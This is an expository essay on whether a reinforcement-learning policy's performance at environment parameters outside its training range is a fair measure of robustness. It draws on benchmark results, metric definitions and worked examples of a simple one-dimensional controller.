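# Testing a learned policy outside its training range as a measure of robustness

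## Policies, parameters and what it means to test outside the training range

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. After each action, the environment produces a new situation and a reward, which is a number that scores the step, and the training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does, usually in the form of a neural network. Most of this training happens in simulation, where the researcher sets physical properties such as the mass of a robot's body or the friction of the floor. Each such setting is an environment parameter, written θ. A common test of a trained policy is to give θ a value that never came up in training. If the policy still scores well, its developers often call it robust, though it is not obvious that the score justifies the term.

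Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained policies to drive a car in the simulator Gran Turismo 7. In each training episode they drew the car's engine power and mass at random from between 75 and 125 per cent of the standard values, and they then tested the policies from 50 to 150 per cent. SPARC, the training method they propose, finished a lap in 99.9 per cent of the settings outside the training range, and they call it "the most robust in this experiment". The simplest policies in the comparison, which received no information about power or mass, finished in 98.75 per cent, with a standard error of 1.25 points. SPARC also did about two per cent better on a lap-time score that counts an unfinished lap as twice the time of the game's built-in driver. These results may show robustness, or the cars may just not have been very hard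 to drive, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward of an episode. Tasks that measure something bad, such as distance from a target, use cost instead of return, and lower is better. The environment and the policy may both have random elements, so comparisons use the expected return, an average over many episodes. Training is also random, because a random number generator supplies the network's initial weights, the parameter values used in training and the actions tried. The number that starts the generator is the random seed, and one complete training from one seed is a training run. Runs that differ only in the seed generally produce different policies. Grooten and colleagues averaged over three runs for the racing task.

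A new value of θ is one kind of distribution shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift as a mismatch between the joint probability distribution of the state, observation, action, next state and reward in a single step of interaction before and after a change in whatever generates it. Five components can change: the starting state, the observation, the execution of actions, the dynamics (how state and action lead to the next state) and the reward. A heavier car, for example, changes the dynamics. This definition is narrower than common usage. A policy that steers into an unvisited part of an unchanged environment also produces unfamiliar data, but the paper does not count that by itself as a shift in the environment because none of the five components has changed.

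### A family of environments

The standard model of a single environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, a reward function R, and a distribution p over starting states. A contextual MDP is a family of these, one for each value of θ:

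M_θ = (S, A, T_θ, R_θ, p_θ), with θ drawn from a distribution p(θ).

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition in which θ, called the "context", changes only between episodes. The actions are the same across the family, but the dynamics, the rewards, the starting states and what the policy observes may all depend on θ. A policy's score over a set of parameter values is its expected return in each M_θ, averaged over the set and weighted by the probability of each θ. Kirk and colleagues then pose the problem that a test is meant to measure, which is to get the highest possible score on a test set of parameter values after training for a limited number of steps on a training set alone.

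θ need not be a physical quantity. In Procgen, a suite of video games with procedurally generated levels, θ is the level's seed, and the standard protocol trains on 200 seeds and tests on all seeds. Seeds have no meaningful order, so no seed is outside the range of the others. Testing outside the range requires a parameter with a scale, such as mass.

For such a parameter, the training range is the set of values from which the training environments were drawn. An in-range test uses new values inside that range, which the literature calls interpolation, and an out-of-range test uses values outside it, which is called extrapolation. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) used the terms this way in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for six control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. They drew training parameters from intervals around the default values. For the out-of-range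 test, they drew every varied parameter from a pair of intervals on either side of its training interval. The racing grid was milder because it also counted as out of range a car of ordinary mass with an unusually strong engine. Tests with two or more parameters allow an intermediate case that Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, in which each value is familiar but the combination is new. This would arise if the light cars in training always had weak engines and the test paired a light car with a strong one.

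### What the policy receives about θ

A policy may receive θ as an input, or it may receive a record of recent observations and actions from which it can infer θ. For example, if a car gathers speed slowly at full throttle, the policy can infer that the car is heavy or underpowered. Or the policy may receive only the current observation, from which it can infer θ only in some cases.

Hiding a parameter from a policy can limit how well it performs. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, illustrate this with a three-state environment in which the same action earns a reward of 10 under one value of the parameter and 1 under another. A policy that cannot observe the parameter picks the same action in both cases, so it cannot be optimal in both. They argue that, in general, a policy that is optimal for every environment in the family is guaranteed to exist only if the parameter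 is one of its inputs.

Outside the training range, though, the extra input can hurt performance. In a second racing experiment, Grooten and colleagues held out the most unusual fifth of about 500 car models for testing and trained policies on the rest. On the Grand Valley track, policies that received the car's true specifications and policies that received only the current observation both finished laps with every familiar car. With the unusual cars, the policies given specifications finished laps with 90.9 per cent, and those without them finished with 95.2 per cent. The policies without specifications also did better on a short rally track, but they did worse on the long Nürburgring. Where specifications hurt performance, the reason may be that an unusual car also gives the policy unusual input, in the form of numbers its network never processed in training.

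The distinction between inferred and hidden parameters is also not sharp, because an agent's state can carry evidence of a hidden parameter. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, simulated an agent on a small grid with a hidden wind that pushes it sideways. The agent drifts, so its position is evidence of the wind, even for a rule with no memory. They measured how much knowing the wind improves a prediction of the next state. The benefit was small, largely because the agent's position already carried evidence of the wind. When they weighted each wind by how often it brought the agent to a given position, 88 per cent of the benefit disappeared. When they moved the agent to a random square every two steps, the benefit rose about ninefold. Their agents acted at random, so the size of the effect for a trained policy is still unknown.

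The policy is frozen in these tests: the tester takes no training data from the new environment and changes none of the network's weights. Kirk and colleagues call this the zero-shot setting. They allow a policy with memory to act differently as its record of the episode grows, but the rule that turns records into actions stays the same. Packer and colleagues distinguish methods that seek one behaviour good enough for every variation from methods whose behaviour adjusts to the variation at hand. A frozen test allows both but excludes further training, because if a policy kept learning, its good score at the new θ might come from the training algorithm and the extra data. Wibowo and colleagues likewise report the immediate effect of a shift separately from any later recovery, which they treat as adaptation.

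### Unseen values and unreachable states

"Extrapolation" has a second meaning in this literature. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) define it as performance in unreachable states. A state is reachable if some policy, not necessarily the trained one, would encounter it in the training environment with more than negligible probability. They tested agents on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by tracing the line segments of a board while avoiding enemies. They started a trained agent on a board that was normal except that one segment was already filled in. No game begins that way, and the change leaves the agent closer to finishing the level, yet its score fell by an order of magnitude. An agent trained on boards with a few filled segments reached 77 per cent of the ordinary score, so the drop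 was not because the altered boards were too hard to play.

Witty and colleagues kept the rules of Amidar the same in all their tests and treated changes to the transition function as a different problem, transfer learning. A test with a heavier car is therefore not extrapolation by their definition, but for Packer and colleagues it is the standard example of it.

Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, uses the definition by states but cites Packer and colleagues for the word, which may have helped blur the difference. In his experiment an agent walks to a goal on a seven-by-seven grid, and the test games put the goal on squares where it never appeared in training. Policies trained with deep Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, completed between 5 and 9 per cent of the test games. The parameter here is the position of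 the goal. A test goal between two training goals has coordinates within the training range, but every state of that game is new because no training game put the goal there. How much the new states differ from the training states depends on how the grid is presented to the agent. With a different learning method, which already did better than deep Q-learning, redrawing the grid so that the agent was always at its centre raised completion after 16 training games from 28 to 90 per cent.

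*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a test value from the same distribution as the training values can lead only to states that are unreachable in training. Its example is a small maze whose background colour varies between environments. Training uses four colours, the test uses white, and no action in training turns the background white.

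A policy tested with a physical parameter outside the training range often still encounters familiar states. A car slightly heavier than any in training can pass through the same positions at the same speeds as the lighter ones, but the way one state leads to the next is new. An out-of-range score alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the policy coped with unfamiliar situations or met familiar ones in a different order.

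### An example that can be solved by hand

Suppose an object sits at position x on a line, and the policy has to bring it to zero. At each step the policy applies a push u, and the object moves by θu:

x(t+1) = x(t) + θu(t).

The parameter θ is the strength of the actuator. The object starts at x = 1, and training draws θ from 0.5 to 1.5. The policy is u = −kx, where the gain k is a number that training sets and the test leaves alone. Substituting the policy into the equation of motion gives x(t+1) = (1 − θk)x(t), and hence x(t) = (1 − θk)^t. As cost, take the sum of the squared distances from zero over all steps. This is a geometric series with ratio (1 − θk)²:

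J = 1 + (1 − θk)² + (1 − θk)⁴ + … = 1/(1 − (1 − θk)²) = 1/(θk(2 − θk)).

The sum is finite only when the ratio is below 1, which requires θk to be strictly between 0 and 2. If θk is 0 or 2, the object never gets closer to zero, and if θk is outside that range, the object keeps moving further away.

Suppose training settled on k = 1. At θ = 1 the first push moves the object exactly to zero, and J = 1, the lowest possible value, since the starting position alone contributes 1. At θ = 0.5 the object covers half the remaining distance at each step, and J = 1/(0.5 × 1.5) = 1.33. At θ = 1.5 it overshoots to −0.5, then moves to 0.25, then −0.125. The cost is still J = 1/(1.5 × 0.5) = 1.33, even though the object now oscillates around zero instead of approaching it from one side.

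This policy has no input for θ. A policy with memory could compute θ after a single push, by dividing the distance moved by u, and bring the object to zero with the next push. Even the current position carries some information about θ, since with k = 1 and a start at 1, it turns negative only if θ is above 1. The example also separates the two meanings of extrapolation. At any positive θ, a push of (y − x)/θ moves the object from x to any other position y, so every position is reachable in training. A test here can use a θ outside the training range, but it never involves a state that was unreachable in training.

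There are three views of what an out-of-range test measures. The first is that performance outside the training range is the right measure of robustness, because deployment will involve parameter values that training did not. The second is that a good result covers only the shift that was tested. The third is that a policy should be called robust only on the basis of a worst case over a stated set of environments or a statistical bound. The choice between them depends on whether the changed task is harder or easier, whether the policy's behaviour changes smoothly and in one direction as θ changes, and how much individual training runs vary around their mean.

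## The case for measuring robustness by performance outside the range

People who build policies for real machines rarely know all the conditions the machines will meet. Motors wear out, a robot may have to lift something heavier than anything in the simulator, and the simulator's friction value may have been wrong from the start. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody can generally predict and model such conditions accurately in advance. A developer should therefore expect the parameter values in use to differ from those in training, and should measure how the policy performs when they do. They propose monitoring the policy's mean return over a test distribution of parameter values, p_test, that differs from the training distribution. They also report that the common practice of picking an algorithm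 by its training return leads to the wrong choice when the aim is a policy that generalises.

A test at new values inside the training range would catch a policy that had memorised particular training environments. But two policies can do equally well at every value in the range and still behave very differently outside it. Suppose the object on a line from the previous section has actuator strengths θ from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. Policy A is the policy with memory from that section, which learns θ from a first push of −x and brings the object to zero with the second. Policy B does the same, except that its estimate of θ cannot leave the training range, so when the true value is 3 it uses 1.5. Both policies have a cost of 1 + (1 − θ)² at every θ in the range, so no test there could separate them. At θ = 3, the first push sends the object from 1 to −2 in both cases. Policy A then brings it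 to zero, for a total cost of 5. Policy B pushes twice as hard as it should, so the object lands on 2 and then jumps between 2 and −2 forever, at infinite cost. A neural network never trained on θ above 1.5 may or may not have a limit like policy B's, and testing it at 3 is a direct way to find out.

A simulator also lets the tester change one factor at a time. On a physical robot, the sensors, motors and load may all change in the same week, and any of them could cause a fall. Zhao and colleagues model these as separate functions with separate parameters, so a tester can change the mass and leave the cameras and motors alone. The tester can also start every policy from the same initial states and repeat the test next year on a new policy. If the expected return drops when only the mass changes, the change in mass caused the drop, although the test does not show how.

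### Six tasks in three versions

The usual form of the test goes back to Packer and colleagues. Their six simulated tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), holding a pendulum upright (Pendulum), and walking with a two-legged robot (HalfCheetah) or a one-legged one (Hopper). In each task they varied two or three physical parameters, such as the pendulum's length and mass, or the robots' motor power, torso density and joint friction.

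Each task has three versions. Deterministic (D) keeps every parameter at its default value, Random (R) uses the training intervals from the previous section, and Extreme (E) uses the intervals on either side of those. For Pendulum, where length and mass are both 1 by default, R covers 0.75 to 1.25, and E covers 0.5 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.5. D corresponds to the fixed simulator that most research used at the time. R represents the conditions in which a developer could sensibly collect training data, and E represents the unusual cases that a policy must handle in use without having trained on them.

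Packer and colleagues compared six training algorithms. Two of them, A2C and PPO, are general-purpose methods with no special way of handling changing environments. The other four add either EPOpt or RL² to one of these. EPOpt trains on the episodes with the lowest returns, and RL² gives the policy a memory of past actions and rewards so that it can adapt to the current environment. They trained every algorithm on each version of each task and tested it on each version, for nine combinations per task. Training took 15,000 episodes and testing 1,000. They ran the whole experiment five times, including the search for good hyperparameters (settings of the training algorithm, such as the learning rate).

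"Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" scores policies by success rate instead of return. For example, an episode of CartPole counts as a success if the pole stays up for at least 195 of 200 steps, and an episode of Hopper if the robot walks 20 metres. The paper's measure avoids a problem with returns: changing a simulator parameter can change the reward directly. A robot with a heavier torso uses more energy, which lowers the reward in these simulators even if the robot walks just as well.

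They reduced the nine success rates to three numbers. Default is the rate for policies trained and tested on D, which they write DD. Interpolation is RR. Extrapolation is a geometric mean of three rates:

Extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3),

where DR is the success rate of policies trained on D and tested on R, and likewise for the others. For feed-forward networks, which have no memory, the averages over the six tasks were as follows, in per cent.

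| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.14 | 76.63 | 63.72 |
| PPO | 78.22 | 70.57 | 48.37 |
| EPOpt-PPO | 85.40 | 85.15 | 59.26 |

A2C and PPO perform almost equally on the default task but differ by 15 points outside the range. EPOpt-PPO is clearly ahead of A2C in range and behind it out of range, though by less than the standard deviation of its own five runs. Supporters of out-of-range testing would hope for a result like this, since a developer with only the first two columns would have chosen EPOpt-PPO. Packer and colleagues concluded more broadly that the plain algorithms generalise better than the specialised ones, but that conclusion rests partly on specialised algorithms that hardly learned. EPOpt-A2C with a feed-forward network succeeded in only 2.46 per cent of episodes on the default task, so its 2.35 per cent out of range has little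 to do with leaving the range.

### How the Extrapolation score is built

A geometric mean is zero whenever one of its factors is zero. An algorithm with success rates of 90, 90 and 0 per cent therefore scores 0, while one with 30, 30 and 30 scores 30. This is defensible, because a method that fails completely under one kind of change is arguably not robust. But a zero can also come from a failure unrelated to leaving the range, as it did for PPO. On Pendulum, the PPO policies trained at the default values (D) never succeeded even at those values in any of the five runs. Policies trained on R succeeded 31.80 per cent of the time in range on average. The Extrapolation score was still 0, however well they did in the Extreme version, because two of its three factors come from policies trained on D.

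PPO's average of 48.37 includes that zero. Without Pendulum, the averages over the other five tasks are 58.4 for A2C, 58.0 for PPO and 60.2 for EPOpt-PPO. The gap between A2C and PPO shrinks from 15 points to 0.4, and EPOpt-PPO moves from second place to first. The ranking that looked like good evidence for out-of-range testing therefore depends on a single task, and one of the algorithms had failed to learn the ordinary version of that task.

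The three factors also measure different things. DR trains at a single point and tests on values close to it. This counts as out of range only because the training range has no width, so a developer who trains on a range of values, as most now do, learns little from the result. DE also trains at a single point but tests on values farther away. Only RE trains on a range and tests beyond it, which resembles deployment. Packer and colleagues tabulate only the combined score, so we can't recover RE from their tables.

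The Extreme version also moves every parameter out of range at once. Pendulum's settings form a square, with length on one side and mass on the other, both from 0.5 to 1.5. R is a smaller square in the middle that takes up a quarter of the area, and E is four squares in the corners that together take up another quarter. Neither version covers the remaining half, where one parameter has a familiar value and the other does not. With three parameters, as in HalfCheetah, the same calculation leaves out three quarters of the volume. Yet a change in one parameter is probably the most common case in practice, for instance when a robot picks up a load. And if a policy fails when power, density and friction are all unfamiliar, the tester can't tell which of them was responsible, so the test loses one of the main advantages of working in a simulator.

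### One parameter or several

Changing two parameters together can be much worse than changing either one alone, or it can be harmless. Suppose that in the object example θ is the force of a motor divided by the mass of the object, and that training kept both between 0.8 and 1.2. The policy u = −x succeeds as long as θ is below 2. It therefore succeeds if only the force changes from 1 to 1.8 (θ = 1.8), or if only the mass changes from 1 to 0.6 (θ ≈ 1.67). If both change, θ = 3 and the object flies off. But a force of 1.8 with a mass of 1.8 gives θ = 1, where this policy is perfect, even though both parameters are far out of range. An average over the corners, where both parameters are out of range, would mix these cases.

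Later protocols cover the part of the square that Packer and colleagues left out. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) tested a method called DALI in three regimes, named Interpolation, Extrapolation and Mixed. The Mixed regime puts one parameter outside the training range and leaves the other inside. DALI extends DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on imagined episodes. DALI adds a network that infers hidden parameters, such as gravity, from the last few dozen observations and actions. It was tested on two tasks from CARL, a benchmark by Benjamins and colleagues that makes the physical parameters of standard tasks adjustable. In Ball-in-Cup, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, under varying gravity and string length. In Walker, a two-legged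 figure walks under varying gravity and actuator strength.

Röder and colleagues trained each method ten times and averaged the middle half of the scores, which limits the influence of unusual runs. On Ball-in-Cup, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95 in range and between 0.14 and 0.37 outside it. When the input was a list of positions and velocities instead of an image, the best version of DALI scored 0.95 in range, 0.68 in the Mixed regime and 0.37 outside. Its score outside the range was 88 per cent higher than that of DreamerV3 trained on randomised parameters without the extra network. It also beat two methods that received the true gravity and string length, which scored 0.23 and 0.28. These results are better evidence for out-of-range testing than the averages from 2018, because all of the methods had learned the task and scored nearly the same in range. Still, 0.37 is a poor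 score, and even the best method could not be trusted with a very short string and weak gravity.

Performance was much better in Walker, with scores of about 0.70 to 0.78 outside the training range and 0.94 to 0.97 inside it. Röder and colleagues attribute this to a less extreme range of actuator strength. But as multiples of the default values, the ranges are the same for every parameter in both tasks. Training covers 0.5 to 1.5 times the default, and the test covers 0.1 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2 times. The same relative distance from the training range lowers scores more in Ball-in-Cup than in Walker, so a statement such as "robust to twice the normal gravity" does not hold from one task to another.

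In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) scaled two parameters, usually torso mass and floor friction, by multipliers from 0.1 to 4.5. They measured the return at every setting on a 15 by 15 grid for each of four tasks, and placed the edge of the familiar region at 3.0. With one multiplier above 3.0 and the other below it, the policies from their method kept high returns on most of the tasks. With both above 3.0, returns fell sharply. A test in the style of the Extreme version would have sampled only the corners of this grid and made the policies look fragile, while a test that varied one parameter at a time would have missed the sharp fall. The full grid shows both the high returns and the fall, but adding a third parameter at the same resolution would raise the number of settings from 225 to 3,375.

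### Mean, drop and width

A grid or curve of returns contains more information than a single number, but papers that compare methods usually report just one number. There are three common ways to compute it.

Zhao and colleagues propose the mean return out of range as a measure of robustness. The drop is the mean return in range minus the mean return out of range. It adapts a measure from Zhang, Ballas and Pineau's *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which subtracts the average return on test seeds from the average return on training seeds. Their seeds set each episode's starting state rather than a physical parameter, but the subtraction is the same.

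The third number is the width of the region of parameter values in which the policy still succeeds. *Acquiring Human-Like Data-Efficient Mechanics Prediction from Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng and Zhu, 2026) uses it for policies that solve mechanics problems by gradually adjusting a candidate solution. In one problem, the policy looks for the curve down which a particle slides from one point to another in the least time, and the parameter is the position of the end point. The policy receives the parameter as an input and earns a reward for each adjustment that shortens the travel time. Peng and Zhu trained policies on one, two or three end points that were very close together, froze them, and tested them on a dense grid of other end points. A test succeeded if the solution matched the known answer with an R² of at least 0.90, where R² is a standard measure of fit with a maximum of 1.

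The policies trained on a single end point succeeded only close to it, while those trained on three succeeded over a region larger than the three single-point regions combined. The same happened with a bending elastic plate, where a policy trained on three similar loads, one of them 5 × 10⁻⁵ megapascals, still reached an R² of about 0.91 at 18 × 10⁻⁵ megapascals. For an engineer, this is probably the most useful of the three numbers, because it shows how far the load can change before the policy stops working. However, it depends on the threshold, and the mechanics give no reason to choose 0.90.

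The three numbers can lead to different conclusions. In the following invented example, the training range ends at θ = 1.5, the entries are returns out of 100, and a return of at least 60 counts as a success.

| Policy | In range | θ = 2 | θ = 2.5 | θ = 3 | θ = 3.5 | Mean out of range | Drop | Succeeds up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 90 | 80 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 45 | 2.5 |
| D | 80 | 65 | 62 | 61 | 20 | 52 | 28 | 3 |

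Policy C has the higher mean, while policy D has the smaller drop and the wider successful region. If success required a return of 70, policy D would fail at every value outside the range, and policy C would have the wider region.

The drop is the least reliable of the three because a policy can reduce it by getting worse in range, so it is only informative alongside the in-range score. Packer and colleagues' figures give EPOpt-PPO a drop of 25.9 points and PPO a drop of 22.2 when Extrapolation is the out-of-range score. PPO looks more robust by this measure, although EPOpt-PPO did better both in and out of range. The smallest drop in their comparison, 5.3 points, belongs to the feed-forward version of EPOpt-A2C, which hardly ever completed a task.

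The mean has a different weakness, since someone has to choose the distribution p_test. Policy C is clearly better if most deployments have a θ between 2 and 2.5, and policy D is clearly better if many have a θ near 3. But the argument for testing out of range began with the claim that nobody can predict the values of θ in deployment. A tester who accepts that claim has no good basis for choosing the weights in the mean, and would do better to publish the return at each θ so that readers can apply their own weights.

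### Values that helped to choose the policy

An out-of-range score is evidence about unseen values only if nobody used those values to choose the policy. In the example of the object on a line, suppose a developer trains four policies with θ between 0.5 and 1.5, gets gains k of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and then tries all four at θ = 2.5. The gains 0.8 and 1 fail, the gain 0.6 has a cost of 1.33, and the gain 0.4 has a cost of 1, the lowest possible. If the developer keeps the policy with gain 0.4 because of this test and reports its cost at θ = 2.5, the policy will seem to extrapolate perfectly. Although no training episode used θ = 2.5, the developer fitted the gain to that value by choosing among the four policies. In range, the chosen policy is mediocre, with a cost of 2.78 at θ = 0.5, where the gain of 1 has a cost of 1.33.

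Usaratniwart and colleagues' method deliberately makes this kind of choice thousands of times. It trains policies only at the default setting, where both multipliers are 1. An evolutionary search proposes 60 variants of the reward function in each of 100 rounds, for a total of 6,000, and each variant trains a policy for 81,920 steps. The search then ranks the variants by their policies' mean return in 25 other environments, with multipliers from 0.1 to 3.0, and continues from the best policy. The final test uses 100 new environments from the same interval. Nearly all of them are outside the training range, but the test is still in-range because the search selected policies for their performance across that interval. This is presumably why Usaratniwart and colleagues put the boundary on their map at 3.0 and not at 1.

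Unlike the evolutionary method, ordinary PPO trained at the default setting with no selection on the wider interval. On Hopper, the evolutionary method reached an average return of 1,674 and PPO reached 622. Some of that difference may come from the better reward function and some from picking the best of many policies, and Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not separate the two. The fairer comparison is with a version of PPO that trained directly on the default environment and the 25 others. That version reached 1,260 on Hopper and did better than the evolutionary method on two of the four tasks. With five trials per method, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

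Selection can also occur without any search, if a researcher trains the same network several times and reports the run that did best on the test. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) give an example from curve fitting in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*. They trained a neural network 1,000 times on noisy points of a curve for x between 20 and 40, starting from different random weights, and measured its error for x between 0 and 50. The runs fitted the training data about equally well, but their errors on the wider interval ranged from about 29 to 185, with an average of about 67. A researcher who reported only the best run would therefore report less than half the average error. Kutz and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, the practice of repeating an analysis until it gives the desired result. Although their example is curve fitting, researchers who test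 control policies have the same incentive to report the best run, and it is stronger outside the training range because the runs differ most there.

Packer and colleagues chose hyperparameters by the success rate on the training version, so the Extreme version did not influence the choice of any policy trained on D or R. But later users of the benchmark can look up the Extreme intervals and keep adjusting a method until it does well on them. Kutz and colleagues recommend a referee who keeps the test data secret and scores what others submit. For a parameter such as mass, the referee would draw the test values privately and run each submitted policy on them once.

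## The case that a result covers only the shift that was tested

If a referee draws the test masses in secret, the score fairly measures how the policy copes with a new mass. It may still be a poor guide to how the policy will handle a worn motor, a tilted camera or a load that slips halfway through an episode. Those who hold that a result covers only the tested shift accept such scores, but object when a developer calls the policy robust without saying what it is robust to.

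### The no-free-lunch argument

Kirk and colleagues argue that "improving generalisation" is an underspecified aim unless the researcher adds assumptions about the new environments. They draw an analogy with Wolpert and Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem. Under that theorem, all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so an algorithm that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Kirk and colleagues think the problems grouped under generalisation are varied enough that a method that helps in some settings could similarly do harm in others. They conclude that researchers should state which group of problems they are working on.

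The object on a line shows how this can happen. The policy u = −kx works for actuator strengths θ between 0 and 2/k, so lowering the gain k from 1 to 0.5 raises the upper limit from 2 to 4. At θ = 2.5, the cost falls from infinity to 1.07. But at θ = 0.2, which is below the training range, the cost rises from 2.78 to 5.26. The lower gain makes the policy more robust to strong actuators but less robust to weak ones, and a tester who tried only θ = 2.5 would see only the improvement.

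This is only an analogy, because the theorem's average includes problems that no robot will meet, such as a motor that reverses direction at random on every step. Real environments have structure, and a method that uses it can improve in many settings without getting worse in any that matter. For example, Policy A from the previous section works out θ from its first push. At any fixed θ, its cost is never higher than that of the policy with k = 1, and it succeeds however large θ is.

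Policy A gets this advantage by assuming that θ stays the same for the whole episode. Suppose it keeps its first estimate, and θ changes from 0.5 to 1.5 after the first push. The object is then at 0.5, and policy A applies a push of −1, which would have been right for the old θ. Because the motor is now stronger, this push sends the object to −1, and the next two send it to 2 and then −4. Under the simple policy with k = 1, the object moves from 0.5 to −0.25 to 0.125, getting closer to 0 with each push. Both values of θ were in the training range, but a sweep over fixed values, even a very wide one, would rank policy A first and not reveal this failure.

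### Five components and the timing of a change

Wibowo and colleagues turn the argument into a rule for reporting results. They split the joint probability of a single step into five factors, with s for the state, o for the observation, a for the action, s′ for the next state and r for the reward:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

The factors are, in order, the five components from the first section: starting state, observation, execution of actions, dynamics and reward. The starting state is a separate source of shift only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics produce every later state. Execution covers changes in how the policy itself runs, such as lower numerical precision or different hardware.

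The timing of a shift also matters, because a component can change between training and testing, during ongoing interaction, or both. Wibowo and colleagues specify a shift by its timing and the components that change, and they would limit any claim of robustness to the combinations tested and the particular changes tried within each. By this rule, "robust to mass" is too broad if the tester tried only masses that stay constant through the episode. When Wibowo and colleagues mapped a selection of published studies onto the five components, each study covered only some of them, and none tested a change in observation or execution.

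The object on a line supports the rule in one case and undermines it in another. Take the policy u = −x with θ = 1, and suppose the sensor reads 0.1 too high. The policy pushes until the reading is zero, so the object comes to rest at −0.1 and adds 0.01 to the cost at every step. The same happens at every θ between 0 and 2, so a sweep over θ with an accurate sensor would not reveal the error. Now suppose the sensor instead doubles every distance. This is also a change in observation, but it makes the policy push twice as hard, which has the same effect as doubling θ, so the sweep over θ predicts the result exactly. A result for one component can therefore carry over to another if someone can show that the two changes have the same effect on the policy.

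The boundaries between components also depend on how the researcher describes the environment. Wibowo and colleagues count noise added to a robot's actions as a change in dynamics because they define the action as the command before the noise. Someone who defined it as the command that reaches the motor could reasonably call the noise a change in execution. Wibowo and colleagues also count a new table colour as a change in starting state and a moving light as a change in dynamics, though someone watching through the camera might classify both as changes in what the robot sees.

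### What the benchmark results show

To test the rule against data, Wibowo and colleagues took published results from two benchmarks and sorted them by component. RL-ViGen, from 2023, tests policies that act from camera images. Robust-Gymnasium, from 2025, disturbs standard control tasks, for instance by adding noise. They measured the loss as a percentage of the score in training:

loss = (training score − test score) / training score × 100%.

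Six training methods were compared on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robotic hand. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the loss in brackets.

| Method | Colour, easy | Colour, hard | Camera view, easy | Camera view, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 65 (24) | 60 (30) | 71 (17) | 16 (81) |
| SGQN | 62 (30) | 32 (64) | 73 (18) | 51 (43) |
| SRM | 59 (12) | 37 (45) | 61 (9) | 13 (81) |
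| SVEA | 42 (18) | 23 (55) | 42 (18) | 9.9 (81) |
| VRL3 | 0 (100) | 0 (100) | 61 (32) | 22 (76) |
| CURL | 0.5 (99) | 0.6 (99) | 61 (29) | 23 (73) |

Harder colour changes hardly affect PIE-G, but moving the camera further raises its performance loss from 17 to 81 per cent. A developer who had tested only colours would have chosen PIE-G, which would have been a mistake for a robot with a badly mounted camera, because SGQN succeeds three times as often under the hard camera change. VRL3 and CURL also do better than PIE-G under that change, although they fail completely with new colours.

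A rank correlation puts a number on how well one ordering predicts another. Rank the n methods on each test, write d for the difference between a method's two ranks, and calculate

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the success rates under hard colour and hard camera changes, the squared differences in rank add up to 44, so ρ = 1 − 264/210 = −0.26. Six methods are far too few to conclude that the true relation is negative, but there is no sign that the colour test predicts the camera test.

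Naming the component that was changed is not always specific enough. In the driving simulator CARLA, Wibowo and colleagues class both weather and road layout as parts of the starting state. Policies trained with SVEA scored about 90 in training, 98 under mild changes of weather, and 3.3 on new road layouts. Describing them as "robust to changes in the starting state" because of the weather result would be badly wrong about new road layouts.

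A third set of results, from Robosuite, includes tests with different robot arms. With new backgrounds, PIE-G scored 305 and DrQ-v2 scored 48. With new arms, PIE-G scored 103 and DrQ-v2 scored 76, and all seven methods lost between 75 and 84 per cent. The methods that cope well with new backgrounds kept a small lead, but it is probably of little use to someone who has to change the arm.

In Robust-Gymnasium, a PPO policy on HalfCheetah had a return of 5,751 without noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the return by 84 per cent, to 901, when added to the observations, and by 34 per cent, to 3,790, when added to the actions. At 0.15, the losses were 89 per cent for observations and 47 per cent for actions. The benchmark also trained policies with noise in the reward and tested them without it. Their returns were higher than the original policy's, by 18 per cent at 0.10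 and 10 per cent at 0.15. These are new policies, so their scores do not measure how a frozen policy responds to a shift.

Noise of 0.10 in a measured joint angle and noise of 0.10 in a motor command are different physical disturbances and need not be equally severe, so this result doesn't show that PPO is more sensitive to observations than to actions. The labels "easy" and "hard" aren't comparable across kinds of change either, because the benchmark's designers chose them separately for each kind. A harder colour change might have hurt PIE-G's performance as much as the camera change did.

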